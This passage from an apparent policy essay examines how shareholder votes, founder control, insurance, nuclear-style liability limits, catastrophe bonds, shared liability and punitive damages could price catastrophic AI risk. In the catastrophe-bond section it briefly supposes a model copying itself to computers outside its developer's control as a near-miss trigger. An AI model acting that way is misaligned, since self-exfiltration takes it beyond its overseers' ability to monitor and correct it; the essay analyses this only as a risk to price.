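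Exxon's managers are also winning shareholder votes again. In 2026 they won 71.2% support for moving the company's legal home to Texas, where the law lets companies restrict shareholder proposals and lawsuits. A proposal for an independent chair won only 15.2%, its lowest result in 16 years (Westcott, 2026, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*).

### How shareholders voted on AI

American shareholders can ask for a vote on a proposal at a company's annual meeting, though the result is usually advisory. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

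Those averages understate support among ordinary investors, because the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data company, estimates the result without these shares by assuming that their holders all voted with the board. The last column of the table uses its figures for Alphabet and a rougher version of its calculation for Meta.

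| Company and subject of the proposal | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without the special shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: oversight of data used in AI | 12% | 12% | 38% |
| Alphabet: misinformation produced by AI | not a repeat | 9% | 29% |
| Alphabet: a board committee's duty to oversee AI | not a repeat | 4% | 12% |
| Meta: oversight of data used in AI | 10% | 10% | about 26% |
| Amazon: effect of data centres on emissions targets | 20% | 18% | has no such shares |

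Microsoft has no controlling founder either, and more than a third of the votes there supported a proposal about AI data in December 2024.

None of the proposals in the table was about mass harm. The Alphabet data proposal, as published in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, mentions risks to "public welfare", but only from the improper use of outside data. The closest to a vote on catastrophic risk was the request to write AI oversight into the duties of Alphabet's audit committee. Its low support may be partly due to the remedy it proposed, since Glass Lewis thinks investors worried about overloading that committee. Alphabet had also created a separate risk committee the previous October.

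The largest funds probably opposed most AI proposals in 2025, since they rarely supported environmental or social proposals of any kind. Some other big investors wanted companies to disclose more. In June 2026 the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a demand that Alphabet explain how it monitors governments' use of its AI and cloud services. The coalition behind the demand managed $1.15 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*).

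BlackRock seems to have opposed Alphabet's board on another subject, a proposal to give every share one vote. On the data company's estimate, 96% of votes outside the special class supported the proposal, and only about 145 million opposed it. BlackRock held about 355 million votes, so it must have cast many of them against the board, unless it didn't vote. Investors who wanted more power over Alphabet mostly did not use the votes they had to ask for more oversight of AI.

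Some shareholder proposals never reached a vote because companies excluded them. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, largely stopped ruling on which proposals companies could exclude. Amazon had tried to exclude twelve in 2025, and the SEC's staff agreed to only five. In 2026 Amazon excluded seven, including one on responsible AI, without review by the SEC's staff.

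### Founders who can outvote everyone else

Tallarita's remaining objection is that index funds have little influence over private companies or companies with a controlling shareholder. Most of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, are one or the other. At the companies' 2026 meetings, founders had 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, despite owning less than 20% of either company's economic value. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's listing also concentrated power with Elon Musk.

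Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust:

| Class of share | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but only 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| F (one share) | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
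| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally no vote |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast all of it, so four people could outvote every public shareholder even if the other three founders disagreed. This applies to shareholder proposals and to the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

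The trust is meant to have five members with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. It can't dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but the directors it elects could, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body devoted to good governance than one devoted to AI safety.

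Founder control could stop an index fund from forcing a delay, just as it stops impatient investors from forcing an early release. The founders' stakes in Anthropic give them the same narrow financial interest as the developer's shareholders in the first table, although they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Investors are therefore relying mainly on the founders' judgment about safety, with the trust as a check.

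A founder's voting control can also let a company dismiss shareholders' warnings. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and its founder had enough votes to defeat them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times. The shareholders might not have prevented the harm even if they had won.

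The special share held by Anthropic's founders will disappear once most of them have left. The board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If shareholders could elect only one group a year, even a united majority would need at least two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

Until then, diversified owners may have more influence over the companies that supply Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft have no founder with a majority of the votes, and Anthropic has promised to buy $110 billion of computing from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft. Their shareholders could ask them to make future contracts conditional on outside safety inspections. Amazon would risk losing Anthropic's business to another supplier, but an index fund would probably own that supplier too.

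## Could insurance, catastrophe bonds or wider liability supply the missing price?

Amazon's shareholders could ask for outside inspections of Anthropic, but an insurer covering Anthropic's accidents would have a stronger reason to insist on them. Insurance is one of several ways to charge developers for risk before a disaster, while the charge can still change what they do.

### How an insurer can make a customer safer

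An insurer charges a yearly *premium* and pays some or all of the customer's losses after an accident. If a warehouse has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would do $10 million of damage, its insurer expects to pay out $100,000 a year and might charge $150,000. Once the insurer has confirmed that new sprinklers halve the risk, competition should bring the premium down to about $75,000. The owner then saves about $75,000 a year, even if they never believed the warehouse would burn down.

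Insurance could help with the kind of short-sightedness Stein described. If an insurer could see safety work that investors can't, and based its premiums on that work, a company that rushed it would report higher costs the same year.

But insurance can make customers careless, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the premises and refusing to cover anyone who skips basic precautions. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm when customers had weak incentives to take care before they were insured and the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the carelessness that cover creates. Trout works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, though it did not fund the research.

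Insurers' record of reducing risk is mixed. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how insurers encouraged brick building in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and later paid for car crash tests. After American law made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions were also changing in those years, so the decline can't all be credited to insurers. A study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them provides better evidence. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still.

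Other insurers reduced their payouts without reducing harm. Some taught employers more about avoiding discrimination lawsuits than about treating their staff fairly. After computer break-ins, some insurers provided lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the hacked company itself, so that nobody could use them as evidence of negligence. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company gains much less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

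In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for rare and very costly accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, seems to have made them safer. An insurer can learn about small accidents by paying for a few, but it has to study the danger first if one claim could ruin it.

### Pricing an accident that has never happened

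Insurers have sometimes judged new dangers well. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one for every 20,000. According to Trout, the insurers' figure proved roughly right. Life insurers had also modelled pandemics before the coronavirus, and they coped with it fairly well.

Insurers do much worse with dangers they have not thought about. Those that covered businesses' lost income had largely overlooked pandemics and suffered heavy losses. Few had charged for terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then stopped covering terrorism until the government stepped in.

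*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make insurers think about AI disasters in advance. One team would write detailed stories of possible disasters, and a separate team of insurance specialists would estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

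Such exercises can reveal a danger that nobody had considered, but they can't show whether the estimated probability is right. If the true chance of a disaster were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 20 years without one would be 82%. After those 20 years, an insurer that had put the annual risk at one in 10,000 would have little reason to revise its estimate.

### What insurers have done about AI

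Insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risk. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in 49 American states. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover a business that injures people or damages property. Few customers' policies contain them yet. Even without them, Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they probably wouldn't cover a month-long power cut.

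Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, while others exclude any "black-box" system that the customer can't explain. The black-box exclusion could apply to every leading model.

AI developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

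The figures support Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have at most $20 billion of cover. The spare capital behind all American property and liability insurance is about $1.1 trillion, roughly a ninth of the $10 trillion of harm in the example. That capital also has to back claims on people's homes and cars.

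AI developers can keep training models after an insurer refuses to cover them, even if the refusal looks like a strong warning from the market. Driving without insurance, by contrast, is illegal in most places.

### What compulsory insurance would add

Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover each for specified catastrophes, including attacks on infrastructure and the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. They could not meet the requirement through a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the developers would have to set up a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, unless the government forced insurers to share the risk.

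At a premium of 10% of the cover, each developer would pay $200 million a year. If halving the danger also halved the premium, each developer would save $100 million a year. That is small compared with the $7.5 billion that shareholders in the $10 trillion example already stood to save, so the premium alone would hardly persuade them to buy the safety measure.

Inspections and conditions could matter much more. If the law forbade developers to train advanced models without cover, an insurer could stop the training by refusing a policy. The insurer would then be a private regulator, and a mutual owned by five rival developers might set easy standards for its members or make it hard for new competitors to join. Trout replies that no single company would control the mutual's board. That would protect the members from one another, but they could still all agree to act against the public interest.

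The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell careful AI companies from careless ones, because insurers have struggled to do so with computer security. Trout accepts that premiums might depend mainly on a company's size and the uses of its products. Such premiums would still discourage developers from expanding, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

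Compulsory insurance against survivable catastrophes would provide some compensation and possibly better supervision. Trout concedes that nobody can insure against extinction, but expects precautions against smaller disasters to reduce that risk too. However, an insurer would have no financial reason to demand a precaution that prevented only extinction, since it would never have to pay that claim.

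### The bargain behind nuclear power

When American companies began planning nuclear power plants, insurers would not cover them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the American nuclear regulator, the law encouraged private investment by limiting what an operator could owe after an accident. Today it works in stages:

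1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public.
2. If the harm is greater, every operator contributes up to $158 million for each of its large reactors, whichever plant had the accident.
3. If that money runs out, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to help the victims.

The second stage, which operators share, would raise about $15 billion from the 95 reactors counted by the Congressional Research Service (2025). The American Nuclear Society puts the total at about $16.1 billion and explains that operators pay the shared part in yearly instalments. They owe it only after an accident, so beforehand they pay only for the private insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides that insurance, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts premiums according to what they find. The shared stage gives operators a reason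 to watch each other, but they already had one after Three Mile Island.

Trout would copy much of this arrangement for AI, as he first proposed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The developer alone would be liable for a short list of catastrophes, up to a fixed limit. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence, which is one of the main obstacles to suing a developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to advanced AI.

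Critics object that the limit is a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the risk of harm above it. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima nuclear accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, about $190 billion at the time. The American scheme would cover less than a tenth of that. The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of such an accident, which nobody knows. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

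A low limit on liability could make a wealthy AI developer less careful. In the earlier $500 billion example, halving the risk was worth $2.5 billion a year to the $1.5 trillion developer's shareholders, or $0.5 billion if victims had only a one-in-five chance of winning. With a $20 billion limit, it would be worth only $0.1 billion, even if victims were certain to be paid. Lawmakers would have to set the limit at $100 billion or more to preserve even the $0.5 billion incentive.

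Trout argues that a high enough limit on liability would barely weaken deterrence, because beyond some level, larger damages hardly increase anybody's precautions. The calculation suggests that for the largest developers, the limit would have to be several times the nuclear figure. A limit would reduce deterrence less for a small developer that could not have paid the damages anyway.

Nuclear accidents are also easier to define than AI incidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what would count as an "AI incident". A radiation leak comes from a known plant, but a criminal, a stolen model and a badly protected electricity network might together cause a power cut. For a terminal catastrophe, neither the compensation nor the limit would matter, and any benefit would have to come from the inspections.

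### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

A *catastrophe bond* pays high interest, but its buyers lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds to protect themselves against hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sell them too. A $500 million bond would work like this:

1. The developer, or *sponsor*, sets up a separate company to sell the bond.
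2. Investors pay that company $500 million, which it keeps in safe assets as *collateral*.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly *coupon* for taking the risk.
4. If an event meets the bond's definition of a disaster, its *trigger*, the company uses the collateral to compensate victims. Otherwise, the investors get their money back at the end of the term.

The victims don't have to worry about whether the developer or an insurer can still pay, because the money is already set aside.

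If the yearly chance of the trigger is 1%, investors expect to lose $5 million a year. They will want more than that for taking the risk. If they charge three times the expected loss, the developer pays $15 million a year. If the developer halves the danger and investors believe it has done so, its yearly payment falls by half, to $7.5 million.

AI Frontiers reports that past catastrophe bonds have paid roughly two to five times the expected loss, with higher multiples for new or poorly understood dangers. For AI, it assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a coupon of 10% to 14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. It suggests the total could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

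The world's catastrophe bonds were worth a little over $50 billion in mid-2025. The same amount in AI catastrophe bonds would cover only about 0.5% of a $10 trillion loss. The table shows what the $1.5 trillion developer would save by halving a 1% yearly risk of such a loss.

| Source of the saving | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| $500 million bond, at three times the expected loss | $7.5 million |
| $2 billion insurance policy, at a premium of 10% | $100 million |
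| $50 billion of bonds, at three times the expected loss | $750 million |
| Shareholders' own stake in the developer | $7.5 billion |
| All the harm to society | $50 billion |

Catastrophe bonds would therefore do little to reward caution. They might be more useful as a source of information, because a bond's price depends mainly on the chance of its trigger, whereas a share price combines the risk of disaster with expected profits. If investors demanded a 3% coupon from one developer and 6% from another for bonds with the same trigger, they would evidently consider the second more dangerous. The size of the danger would be harder to infer. With coupons at two to five times the expected loss, a 3% coupon could mean a yearly risk of anything from 0.6% to 1.5%.

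Investors would also want a higher return because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their shares at the same time, which a hurricane in Florida seldom does. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

The proposal would adjust each developer's coupon using an index of its safety practices, compiled from independent tests and audits. The coupon would therefore distinguish careful developers from careless ones only as well as those tests and audits did. Investors' own opinions would show mainly in the bond's trading price.

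### What should count as the disaster?

A bond could pay out when a court awards damages. This ties the payment to proven harm, but victims might wait years for it. A bond could instead pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total, which avoids arguments about whose model caused them. But then one developer's carelessness would cost every developer's investors money.

A bond triggered by a measured event pays out faster but may not pay for the disaster it was meant to cover. The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in 2017 to help poor countries fight outbreaks. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo the next year killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country.

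Developers also shouldn't write their own triggers. Investors lose money when a bond pays out, so they would accept a lower coupon if the trigger were so narrow that it was unlikely to be met. A developer that only wanted to look responsible would prefer a narrow trigger too.

Extinction would not be a useful trigger for a catastrophe bond. Investors would lose their money whichever bond they had bought, so they would not demand extra return for bearing that risk, and the developer would pay close to nothing for it however large the danger.

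A *near-miss* trigger could partly avoid this problem. The bond might pay out if a model copied itself to computers outside the developer's control, even if nobody was hurt. Investors would then lose money when it was still useful to them. They would also learn faster, because near-misses happen more often than catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a near-miss were 10%, the $500 million bond would cost $150 million a year at the same multiple, and halving that chance would save $75 million a year.

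The money should go to somebody other than the developer, perhaps a fund for safety research, because otherwise the developer would profit from its own near-miss. The developer would also have to report the event, and might avoid looking for escaped copies, much as DuPont avoided studying PFOA. It might also prevent copying without making the model's aims any safer. Break-ins like those of July 2026 would make a better trigger, since the victims can report them.

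### Making developers pay for each other's accidents

Under Friedman's proposal, *shared residual liability*, if a developer could not pay all the damages it was responsible for, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He modelled it on the funds through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer. Each developer's contribution would depend on how risky it was, judged by its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

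Imagine five developers worth $1.5 trillion each, one of which has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. After an accident, that developer would pay its $1.5 trillion and the other four would lose their entire $6 trillion. Halving the risk would still save its own shareholders only $7.5 billion a year, but it would save the other developers' shareholders $30 billion, so those shareholders would gain by paying for the $20 billion safety measure themselves.

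The pressure therefore comes from competitors. Friedman hopes they would agree on audits and share tools for controlling AI models, and suggests exempting such agreements from competition law. The companies would also need to see inside each other's laboratories, which they may resist in a close race.

The contributions might not reward care either. A cautious developer with a lot of computing power could owe more than a reckless one with less. It could also lose everything if any of four rivals had an accident, which it can't directly prevent. Developers abroad, or ones nobody had thought to include, could cause a disaster without having contributed.

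Friedman considers the objection that developers would take more risks if others shared the cost. His main answer is that the responsible developer should pay until it has nothing left. That works in theory, but after a disaster a government might not allow one company's mistake to bankrupt the whole industry. If developers expected a rescue, they would have less reason to watch each other.

For survivable catastrophes, this proposal puts far more money at stake than insurance or bonds could. But it would add nothing for one that nobody survived, because nobody would be left to collect from the other developers.

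### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when they cause smaller accidents. Courts can already add *punitive damages* to the compensation a victim receives. Weil would use them to charge developers for the risk of harm too large to compensate.

Suppose a developer's AI agents cause a $100 million accident every two years on average, and each accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning into a $10 trillion catastrophe. The developer could pay only $1.5 trillion of that, so the court would add a thousandth of the other $8.5 trillion, or $8.5 billion, to the damages for each small accident. On average, the developer would pay an extra $4.25 billion a year, which equals the expected harm it would otherwise not pay for.

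Unlike insurance or pooled liability, these damages could in principle cover extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the damages. A one-in-50,000 chance would add $1.6 trillion, about Anthropic's entire value in early December 2026. At higher probabilities, the developer would again be unable to pay the full damages.

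The extra damages would depend heavily on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. In the $10 trillion example, they would be $8.5 billion if a court accepted one expert's estimate of one in 1,000, but $85 million if it accepted another's estimate of one in 100,000.

The scheme also works only if small accidents and large ones have the same causes, which they may not. Weil therefore wants the extra damages to apply only to the extent that precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The rule would do little to deter developers if a catastrophe is likely to come without smaller accidents first. It would also give them more reason to hide the accidents they do have.

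American law would have to change a good deal. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in the example they are 85 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change, but the Supreme Court based its limit on the Constitution, so an ordinary law might not be enough.

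### Which proposals need a law?

A developer could buy insurance or sell a catastrophe bond without any new law, and lenders and large customers could require it to. But priced at three times the expected loss, the $500 million bond costs the developer $10 million a year more than its expected payout, and a company worth $1.5 trillion has little need for protection against a $500 million loss. Trout adds that overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance, so the founders who most underestimate the danger would be the least likely to buy it voluntarily.

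Shared liability, a nuclear-style limit and Weil's punitive damages would all probably need legislation. But Weil argues that courts could apply strict liability to the training of unpredictable AI systems without new legislation, as they already do for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. That would help the victims of survivable accidents, though developers would not know the rule until a court had decided the first case.

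Trout also suggests that governments could charge developers a premium for disasters too large for any private insurer. For extinction, he notes, this premium would really be a tax on danger, and the government could spend the money on safety. Developers would pay it every year while they were still solvent, whereas Weil's damages would have to wait for a small accident. But officials would have to estimate the risk, because no investor could profit from estimating it more accurately.
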